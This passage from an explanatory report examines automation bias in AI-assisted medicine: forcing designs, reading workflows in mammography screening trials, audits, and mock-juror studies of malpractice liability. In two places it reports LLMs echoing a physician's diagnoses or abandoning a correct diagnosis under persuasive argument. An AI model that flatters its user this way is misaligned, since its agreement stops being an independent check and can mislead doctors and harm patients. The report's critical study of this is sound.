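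Yet forcing did not improve results overall, with participants finding the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% with immediate advice. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters was about 67% with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the advice was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also criticizes forcing for reducing reliance on correct advice. If those effects stayed the same size, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI erred on fewer than about one question in five.

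Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale) but did not find the task harder. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose software based on its doctors' preferences could therefore end up with the less safe version.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, but this depends on the measure. When participants had to name both the ingredient and the best substitute, forcing raised scores on questions with wrong advice from 2% to 11% for people high in the trait, and from 3% to 6% for the rest. For the ingredient alone, both groups gained about the same amount (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, respectively).

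Forcing designs have done worse in medical settings. *AI Watchdog* describes a study with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They did worst among people low in need for cognition.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test with an AI that gradually broke down. The 48 participants were physicians and final-year medical students, with students making up more than a third. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, after learning that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. The AI was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants had to give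 their own answer before they saw the AI's.

In the last ten, where the AI was always wrong, participants who had answered first scored 52%, and those who saw the AI's answer from the start scored 65%. There were only two possible answers, so the groups followed the wrong advice 48% and 35% of the time, respectively. Answering first gave no protection and may have made things worse. Only one participant in eight mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and when the researchers asked directly, fewer than four in ten had noticed.

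The participants who answered first gave initial answers that stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. If so, an accuracy figure can undermine a forcing design by making doctors doubt answers they have worked out correctly. The experiment is an extreme case, though, because few hospital programs would go from 90% to zero within 40 patients. In the last block, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording, which may have confused people.

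### AI that lists contrary findings or criticises a diagnosis

An AI can also present its evidence without recommending anything. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this approach, called evaluative AI, with programs that recommend one answer and then give reasons for it. For a skin lesion, an evaluative program would narrow the possibilities to a few plausible diseases, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and list the findings for and against each. For the breathless man, it might list his swollen calf as evidence for a clot and his clear lungs as evidence against pneumonia. His doctor would then see the contrary finding without looking for it.

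Results so far are poor for designs that show evidence for and against each option, though the idea makes sense. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), a behavioural experiment outside medicine, this evidence did not improve decisions. Everyone who received evidence from an AI took longer, and many read it only superficially. A list of contrary findings helps only people who weigh it, and ordinary explanations have the same weakness. Clinicians might take more care over a patient than these participants took over an experimental task, but a clinical trial would have to show this.

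In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 respond to the clinician's own reasoning. They instructed it to make its own list of diagnoses and compare it with the clinician's. It then pointed out where the two lists agreed and disagreed, criticised both, and invited discussion. One group of clinicians gave their answers first and always received this comparison. The other group saw the AI's opinion first and could ask for the comparison.

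*AI Consilium* reports that both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources, but that working together brought no clear advantage over the AI alone. The trial can't show what the criticism contributed, because no group received GPT-4's opinion without access to the comparison. An experiment on automation bias would also need cases where the AI's criticism was wrong, since a persuasive objection can lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

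An LLM can also fail in the opposite way, by abandoning a good objection. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports simulations with 61 cases in which LLMs received helpful or misleading input from a clinician. As the title indicates, this input could make the models' recommendations better or worse. The researchers also measured how often a model dropped a correct diagnosis after reading a plausible argument for a wrong one. If a doctor argues with such a model until it agrees with her, its agreement is not an independent check, although it may feel like one.

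An interface can also let clinicians question the AI. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes a program that lets kidney specialists and obstetricians trace how a patient's estimated risk changed and see which factors mattered most. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively and took slightly longer, though the difference in total time was not significant. This suggests that experienced doctors will check an AI's reasoning if the screen makes it easy. An LLM that only asked the doctor questions, such as which finding doesn't fit her diagnosis, would avoid giving her an answer to anchor on. There seems to be no clinical trial of that design.

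### Errors caught, advice lost and time added

The experiments used different tasks and comparison groups, so the figures below can't rank the designs.

| Design | Source | Errors caught | Correct advice lost | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Qazi and colleagues | No separate figure; combined score up 7.6 points | No separate figure | No figure |
| Explanations from a biased program | Jabbour and colleagues | No significant benefit | No figure | No figure |
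| Step-by-step reasoning, compared with a single diagnosis | Spitzer and colleagues | About the same | None; physicians followed slightly more of it | No figure |
| Delay, request button or answering first | Buçinca and colleagues | Over-reliance 48%, compared with 64% | About 5 points of accuracy (calculated) | 30 seconds for the delay; no figure for the others |
| Answering first, with a failing AI | Schlicker and colleagues | None; over-reliance 48%, compared with 35% | No figure | No figure |
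| Evidence for and against | *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* | Decisions no better overall | No figure | Slower; no figure |
| Comparison and criticism | *From Tool to Teammate* | No separate figure | No separate figure | No figure |

The gaps in the last column matter because doctors are short of time. If a doctor consults the software 40 times in a shift, a 30-second delay each time would add 20 minutes, most of it spent waiting for correct advice. A hospital could save some of that time by delaying the advice, or requiring a written reason for accepting it, only when a signal like Qazi's light turns red. The doctor would then miss less of the correct advice, but she would get no extra protection when all the models make the same error and the light stays green. Nobody seems to have tested this combination with clinicians.

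## Workflows that decide when the clinician sees the AI's answer

A hospital can try to prevent automation bias by changing what appears on the screen, changing when the clinician sees the AI's answer, or withholding that answer altogether. The order in which the clinician and the AI answer matters because the first answer can anchor whoever answers second, and because some orders leave nobody able to notice a mistake.

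### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Steps | Who can anchor whom | Where someone can still catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI's answer appears with the case, and the clinician then decides | The AI can anchor the clinician | Only in the clinician's own check |
| Clinician first, then AI | She records an answer, sees the AI's, and keeps or changes her own | Her first answer can anchor her, and also an LLM that receives it | When she compares the two answers |
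| Independent readings | She and the AI answer separately, and a second clinician settles any disagreement | Nobody, before the comparison | In cases where the two answers differ |
| AI as a second reader | The AI replaces or joins a human reader, and a panel discusses the cases that any reader flagged | Knowing who raised a flag can influence the panel | In the panel's discussion |
| AI sorts the cases | The AI scores every case, and people read some twice, some once and perhaps some not at all | The score can anchor whoever reads the case | In the cases people read; otherwise only when symptoms appear or at the next screening |

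Suppose an LLM wrongly ranks pneumonia first for the breathless man who has a clot. If his doctor sees that list before she has thought about the case, she can catch the mistake only by checking the answer herself. If she has already written "clot", the conflict between the two answers gives her a reason to order a scan. But if she would have written "pneumonia" too, answering first makes no difference, because the two answers agree and nothing prompts her to look more closely.

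*Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of screening technology, describes a US Food and Drug Administration rule that radiologists must interpret a mammogram before they see the marks made by older computer-aided detection (CAD) software. Most of those marks were false, and in one study radiologists rejected 97.4% of them. Deciding when to show the AI's answer is harder when the AI is usually right, because seeing it late may protect a doctor from its errors but may also make her less willing to accept its corrections.

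### First or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the timing of the AI's answer with 70 American physicians, 39 of them residents. Each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes, the same ones Goh, Gallo and colleagues used in their GPT-4 trial.

In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each vignette into a customised GPT-4 and saw its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before they answered. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered alone, pasted the vignette and their answers into GPT-4, and then kept or revised those answers. GPT-4 critically compared the two sets of answers in a joint summary, which showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed each diagnosis.

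| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Clinicians scored 6.8 percentage points higher with the AI second (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) and 9.9 points higher with the AI first (4.7 to 15) than with conventional resources. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, and neither group differed significantly from the AI alone. The 90% reported for the AI in the paper's abstract seems to be its median score of 89.5%, rounded.

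The 75% comes from the AI-second group's own first answers, because no separate group worked without AI. Some of that group's improvement may therefore come from taking a second look.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second group (1.1 to 16). GPT-4 scored higher than the physicians did alone, and Everett and colleagues planted no errors in its output, so a physician who simply copied it would have done well. Seeing the AI's answer first therefore helped physicians benefit more from good advice, but the trial can't show which order better protects them from bad advice. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, which included planted errors, the order made little difference, and the altered categories misled readers in about a third of cases either way.

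In this trial's AI-second group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw GPT-4's answer, but fell in 12.

The improvement over conventional resources was much larger than the two points GPT-4 had added in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design. A simpler explanation is that a member of the research team showed everyone how to paste the whole vignette into a ready-made prompt, so nearly every physician saw a full answer from GPT-4. That would support Goh's suspicion that poor prompting had held back the physicians in his trial. Participants in the newer trial also had more experience with generative AI, since only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in Goh's.

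### When the AI sees the doctor's answer first

GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. To test whether it did, Everett and colleagues compared 29 analyses it wrote without seeing a physician's answers with 29 it wrote after receiving them. GPT-4's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of the cases where it had not seen them and 48% of the cases where it had. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%.

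The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, and it covered only two vignettes. They also counted a diagnosis wherever it appeared on GPT-4's list of five, so GPT-4's first choice may have stayed the same, with the physician's diagnoses added below it. Still, the difference is large and makes GPT-4's agreement less informative.

Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time (all numbers here are invented). An AI that hasn't seen her answer agrees with her in 80% of the cases where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the chance that she is right from 75% to 92%. If the AI sees her answer first, it might agree in 90% of the cases where she is right and 60% of those where she is wrong. The ratio is then 1.5, and agreement raises the chance only to 82%. The AI also contradicts only 40% of her wrong answers, compared with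 80% when it hasn't seen them.

She may not notice the difference. Agreement is pleasant, and an AI that agrees more often will seem more reliable.

The remedy is to separate the two analyses in the software instead of relying on an instruction. A program could send the case to the LLM alone, store its answer, and reveal it only after the doctor has recorded her own. Neither answer could then influence the other. But the doctor can still pass her theory to the LLM through the case description, as the hepatitis researcher did with "Raynaud's phenomenon". That problem didn't arise in Everett's trial because the researchers wrote the vignettes.

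### Less interaction, sometimes better results

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared several workflows in four studies. The participants were 14 radiologists reading knee MRIs, 44 people from a medical school and its hospital reading ECGs, 16 orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees watching endoscopy videos.

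| Accuracy | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI first | 84% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Clinician first, then AI | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Independent readings, second clinician settles disagreements | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

In independent reading, which Cabitza and colleagues call "displacement", no clinician sees the AI's answer. If the first clinician and the AI agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second clinician's answer is final. This arrangement gave the highest accuracy in three of the four studies, although in the X-ray study its lead over the clinician-first arrangement was not statistically significant.

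The researchers simulated this arrangement by drawing clinicians' unaided answers at random from the recorded data, so no clinician worked this way in the studies. A real second reader who knew that a case was in dispute might read it differently.

The arithmetic shows why the arrangement can work. In the knee study, clinicians were right 76% of the time and the AI 80%. If their errors are unrelated, the final answer is right in three situations:

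- The first clinician and the AI are both right: 0.76 × 0.80, or 61% of cases.
- Only the AI is right, and the second clinician agrees with it: 0.24 × 0.80 × 0.76, or 15%.
- Only the first clinician is right, and the second clinician agrees with her: 0.76 × 0.20 × 0.76, or 12%.

These add up to 87% after rounding, matching the simulation. For endoscopy, the same method predicted 89%, but the simulation gave 85%. Errors that coincide on hard cases would explain such a shortfall.

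Rearranging the formula shows that independent reading beats the AI alone when the square of the clinicians' odds of being right exceeds the AI's odds. At 76% accuracy, a clinician's odds are about 3.2 and their square is about 10, so independent reading beats any AI less than about 91% accurate. The ECG readers were right only 54% of the time, so the square of their odds was about 1.4, while the AI's odds were 2.3. Having a second weak reader settle disagreements therefore gave a worse result than the AI alone. As an AI improves, the person who settles disagreements must be more skilled for independent reading to beat it.

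In Cabitza and colleagues' figures, the clinician-first arrangement did worse than the AI alone in three of the four studies. The figures therefore don't support their claim that every arrangement combining people and AI beat both people alone and AI alone.

In both studies that compared the two workflows, clinicians did better when they saw the AI's answer first than when they gave their own answer first. In the ECG study, however, different clinicians used each workflow, and the 54% for clinicians alone comes only from the group that answered first. If the group that saw the AI's answer first was already better at reading ECGs, the comparison exaggerates the advantage of that workflow.

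### An extra reader in breast screening

Breast screening offers the largest test of these arrangements, because many European programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 54,991 women in which an AI read the mammograms alongside two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results. A case went to a panel discussion if the AI's score was high enough, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

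Independent reading prevents anchoring at the first stage, but the panel can still treat a radiologist's flag differently from the AI's. The panel recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Among the recalled women, 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the AI.

That last comparison favors the AI, because a panel that recalls only the most suspicious AI-flagged cases will find cancer in a larger share of them. A fairer comparison counts all the flagged women. The panel's recalls led to about 10 cancer diagnoses for every 1,000 women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with about 5 for every 1,000 whom only one radiologist had flagged. The panel may therefore have dismissed too many of the AI's flags, which would be under-reliance. But the researchers note that the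 AI may detect signs that people find hard to see, so the low recall rate does not necessarily mean the panel distrusted the AI. Hiding the source of each flag from the panel would help separate the two explanations.

### How MASAI sorted mammograms

The MASAI trial used AI scores to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

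Radiologists saw the AI's overall risk score from the start. For examinations with scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist chose to show them. Radiologists were instructed to do this at the end of the reading, after looking for suspicious areas themselves. One reason to delay the marks is that, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support spent less time on the rest of the breast.

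| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The last row comes from the trial's final results, published in January 2026. Interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result and before the next round, are the best available check on what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

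The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI, and the confidence interval rules out an increase that large. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* goes further, with "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. There were 11 fewer cases with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

With interval cancers counted as missed, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But screening with AI found 76 more cancers and prevented at most about 11 from appearing between screenings. Most of the others would presumably have been found at a later screening or never caused trouble. Finding a dangerous cancer two years sooner is valuable, and most of the extra cancers were small and invasive. Later screening rounds will show more clearly how much the women benefited.

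Even so, MASAI is strong evidence for the programme as a whole. Radiologists did 44% less reading, and the women were no worse off by any of these measures.

### Why good programme results can coexist with automation bias

A programme can find more cancers even if its radiologists become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose that an AI marks 80 of 100 cancers and misses 20. Without AI, radiologists would find 62 of the 80 and 12 of the 20, for a total of 74. With AI, they find 74 of the 80 but only 6 of the 20, for a total of 80. The total rises, but six women miss a diagnosis they would have had without AI. These numbers are invented, though the totals are close to the two sensitivities in MASAI. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers' sensitivity fell by a similar proportion on the cancers that the AI had missed.

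Similarly, MASAI's two groups had almost the same number of false alarms, but radiologists with AI could have accepted many of its wrong flags and raised correspondingly fewer false alarms of their own.

MASAI's radiologists were told to recall the women the AI flagged as the highest-risk 1% or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should make the final decision. But the recall rate doesn't show whether the flags they rejected were false alarms. To determine that, researchers would have to find out how many of the roughly 400 women in this group who weren't recalled turned out to have cancer.

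Hernström and colleagues also encouraged radiologists in the trial to let the score influence them. They wanted to create a "beneficial bias", so that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms in low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers in high-risk ones. This is sensible as long as the scores are accurate, because a low score is then evidence against cancer. But when a woman's cancer gets a low score, the same bias makes the radiologist more likely to miss it, and only one radiologist reads her mammogram.

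*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 460,000 women in Germany. For each examination, the 119 radiologists chose whether to use an AI viewer, which tagged examinations that looked clearly harmless as "normal". If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert then showed where to look.

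Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. An alert that appears after the first judgement can therefore catch missed cancers. The "normal" tag appeared before the reading. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The tagged images were probably easier, so the shorter time doesn't prove that the tag made radiologists less careful.

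After adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, this comparison is weaker than MASAI's.

### Cases that nobody reads

If radiologists add little to the examinations that an AI rates as safe, a programme could stop having them read those examinations. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal", 57% of the total. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, with 15% fewer recalls. Radiologists found 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers despite a "normal" tag, and these would have been missed.

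A later trial tested this arrangement on 31,301 women, all of whom also had the standard double reading. An abstract reproduced by the Institut national du cancer gives a 63.6% reduction in radiologists' workload. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that detection rose by over 15% and recalls by around 14%. Two radiologists still read the exams that the AI classified as low risk, so they could find cancers that they would not see in routine use.

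When nobody reads a woman's case, automation bias can't occur, but nobody can correct the AI's errors either, so the programme depends entirely on the AI's accuracy for her result.

Sorting can also change how people read the remaining cases. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations without AI, half of which showed cancer. They flagged 59% of the examinations, while the original radiologists had flagged 34% during ordinary screening. The study readers found more of the cancers (84%, compared with 64%) but correctly cleared far fewer healthy women (67%, compared with 96%). Part of the difference may be due to the laboratory setting, where a false alarm harms nobody. Radiologists who read only high-risk cases might still become more likely to flag an examination.

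When these readers also saw results from an AI set for ordinary screening, they found 78% of the cancers and cleared 85% of the healthy women. The AI had moved them towards its own higher threshold for flagging possible cancer, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers.

### What a mandatory first answer costs

Having clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's, a form of cognitive forcing, takes time. In Everett's trial, physicians spent an average of 688 seconds on each case when they answered first and 631 seconds when they saw the AI's answer first, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

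Another drawback is that doctors may not follow the workflow properly. Those six physicians were all in the AI-second group, and their lapses included pasting in the vignette without their own answers, even in a one-hour study with a facilitator present. In a busy clinic, doctors could satisfy the rule by typing "chest infection?" and moving on, leaving the hospital with a record of first answers given without thought.

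A careful first answer has the opposite drawback, because the doctor may not want to give it up. In the knee study by Cabitza and colleagues, radiologists who answered first improved only from 76% to 77% accuracy after seeing an AI that was right 80% of the time. The physicians who used CORA also answered first, and often rejected correct advice.

The best argument for having clinicians record an answer before they see the AI's may be that it shows what they thought without AI. A hospital can use these first answers to calculate unaided accuracy, notice if it starts to fall, and measure how often clinicians switch from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, after seeing the AI's. The record may also matter to jurors if a missed diagnosis leads to a lawsuit. For measurement, a hospital could ask for first answers in only a random tenth of cases, which would add little work and give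 doctors less reason to treat them as a formality.

### Test cases and audits

A hospital could also mix past cases with known answers into the daily work and attach wrong AI output to some of them, to measure directly whether clinicians catch the AI's errors. The 60-case test by Taib and colleagues shows that the method can reveal a large effect with only ten readers, although they read the cases in a study rather than in their daily work.

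Test cases would have to be rare in live work, because readers who expect many cancers flag more examinations as suspicious. With so few cases, a hospital could only roughly estimate how often any one radiologist catches the AI's errors. Most of MASAI's radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. If one in 250 were a test, a radiologist would see about 20 a year. If she caught the AI's error in 14 of them, her true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The results would be much more informative about a whole department. The hospital would also need to ensure that no test case led to a letter or an appointment for a real patient.

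Audits of disagreement use real cases instead. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) recommends routine local audits of AI systems, which can reveal patterns that overall detection rates miss. In ScreenTrustCAD, for example, sorting cases by who had flagged them showed that the panel recalled few of the women whom only the AI had flagged. The German programme could audit the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected by checking which of the women concerned later developed cancer.

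Such an audit misses cases in which the clinician and the AI made the same mistake, including those in which the AI caused the clinician's mistake. To find them, a hospital also has to review some cases in which the two agreed. In breast screening, it could start with interval cancers. Reviewers could reread the earlier mammogram for each one without seeing the AI's score, then look up the score. If the cancer was visible and the score was high, the radiologist had dismissed a correct warning. If it was visible and the score was low, both had missed it, and the hospital could learn whether the low score had contributed to the radiologist's error only by having radiologists read similar cases without the AI.

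## How liability and regulation affect reliance on AI

A record of what the doctor and the AI each concluded helps a hospital find errors, but a patient's lawyer can use it too. Suppose an LLM lists a clot as the most likely cause of a man's breathlessness, but his doctor diagnoses pneumonia and orders no scan. If he dies of the clot, the record will show that she dismissed a correct warning. If the LLM had listed pneumonia first and she had agreed, she could at least point to its advice in her defence. A doctor who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to go along with the AI even when she doubts it.

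In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). AI matters most to the question of breach, which depends on whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor might, not on whether she was right. According to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), there are few precedents for how AI affects malpractice liability, so the evidence comes mostly from people judging invented cases.

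### Mock jurors and missed scans

In a 2025 NEJM AI study, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 people to act as jurors. About half read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and the rest about one who had missed a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what they told the jurors about an AI that had read the same scan. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of jurors who sided with the patient in each version.

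| What jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and misses something in 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist overrode a correct AI flag, the share of jurors who sided with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when no AI was used. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, jurors were not significantly less likely to side with the patient than when no AI was used. The incentive to agree with the AI therefore seems to come mainly from the penalty for overriding it. Pointing to the AI's advice is a weaker defence than it sounds, unless jurors also learn that the AI rarely misses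 anything.

Telling jurors the AI's error rate made them more lenient, especially about the bleed; for the cancer, the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The error rates helped both the radiologists who had agreed with the AI and those who had overridden it, which left much of the gap between them in place. The gap narrowed from 23 points to 15 for the bleed and went from 15 to 17 for the cancer. Disclosing error rates may protect radiologists in court without doing much to reduce their incentive to agree with the AI.

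The jurors' reaction to a dismissed flag is partly reasonable. The AI caught the bleed, which suggests it was detectable, and this radiologist had a warning that radiologists without AI don't get. Even the 50% figure isn't obviously an excuse, since a flag that is right half the time is a good reason to look at the scan very carefully. But jurors hear only about the flag that proved correct, not the false ones the radiologist rightly dismissed. Bernstein fears that doctors will respond with defensive medicine, ordering extra scans and tests that raise costs and worry patients.

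A follow-up in *Nature Health* (2026), with 282 participants, tested whether the radiologist's workflow changes the verdict. In the case, as described by Penn State, a radiologist again missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% of participants who learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, found a breach of duty, compared with 53% of those who learned that the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

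That 53% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier study, so a second reading may remove most of the penalty for overriding. Jurors seem to have given credit for effort to a radiologist who missed the same bleed twice. The evidence that reading first makes doctors more accurate is mixed, so the workflow that jurors prefer could protect the doctor more than the patient. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice will also take radiologists longer, a trade-off he thinks practices should consider.

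### Following or rejecting a treatment recommendation

Bernstein's jurors judged missed findings, whereas an earlier study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, looked at treatment decisions. It tested legal scholars' prediction that doctors would risk liability if they followed an AI's advice to depart from standard care.

In one experiment, participants read a vignette in which an AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The physician accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment always harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with American and German adults, and in 2023 and 2024 with German physicians.

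| Average rating | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

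Comparing physicians who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's opinion. In 2020, the AI's agreement raised the American rating by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. Tobia and colleagues point out that the physicians who agreed with the AI had followed wrong advice, and those who disagreed had rejected correct advice. Participants were therefore more forgiving of over-reliance than of under-reliance.

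The 2020 pattern appeared again in 2023, and Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the result has held up. But the AI's agreement raised American participants' ratings by only 0.42 points in 2023, about a third of the earlier figure. People may have become more used to the idea that AI makes mistakes, or the two samples may have differed in some other way.

The German physicians' judgments are relevant to liability because German courts usually appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. These physicians judged their fictional colleague more leniently than laypeople did. When he gave the unusual dose, they rated him 0.76 points lower if the AI had recommended a different one. When he gave the standard dose, a different recommendation from the AI lowered his rating by only 0.24 points, which was not statistically significant. Following standard care may therefore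 protect a German doctor who overrides an AI, although the sample was only 248 physicians from four academic hospitals.

### How strong is the incentive?

All these participants judged cases in which the patient had already been harmed. A doctor deciding what to do also has to consider how likely each choice is to cause harm, so the incentive is weaker than the verdicts alone suggest.

Suppose the breathless man's doctor and the LLM disagree about whether he has pneumonia or a clot, and that missing either would harm him equally. Suppose also that the brain bleed figures apply, so she would lose a lawsuit 73% of the time after overriding correct advice and 50% of the time after following wrong advice. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the LLM is wrong, following it gives her a 45% chance of harming him and losing (0.9 × 50%), while overriding it gives her a chance of about 7% (0.1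 × 73%). The two risks are equal when she is about 59% sure that the LLM is wrong. Without the jurors' bias, they would be equal at 50%, so the bias should change her decision only when she is between 50% and 59% sure.

Liability gives doctors a much stronger incentive to agree with an AI when agreeing is nearly harmless. If an AI flags a possible bleed, a radiologist is unlikely to be sued for ordering an unnecessary scan, so she has little legal reason to dismiss a flag.

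These studies measure how people judge doctors, and they don't show that those judgments make doctors rely on AI more. When asked to explain their decisions, none of the Danish physicians in Huang's study mentioned liability, but nearly all of the Spanish GPs did. To measure how liability affects reliance, researchers could give doctors wrong AI advice under different liability rules and compare how often they change a correct answer to a wrong one.

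### The AMA's proposal

On 9 November 2026, the American Medical Association's House of Delegates voted to seek laws protecting physicians from liability for not using an AI tool or for rejecting its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. When a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the physician. According to Bettelheim, the AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance.

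The mock-jury results support part of this case, because they suggest that a doctor can lose a lawsuit over a judgement that was reasonable at the time. Bettelheim also quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who argue that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume that the operator controls the technology. The researchers found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Contracts can also shift the cost through indemnification clauses, which oblige one party to cover the other's losses. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's liability framework, published in October, targets vendors' use of these clauses.

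But a broad shield for doctors who decline an AI's advice could leave some patients with nobody to sue. Suppose the LLM correctly warns of a clot and the doctor dismisses the warning without examining the man's calf. The LLM worked, so its vendor has not sold a defective product. If the shield also protects the doctor, the family can't recover damages from either. Malpractice law already excuses a reasonable refusal in principle, so the shield would make the most difference where the refusal was careless or where a jury would have judged it unfairly.

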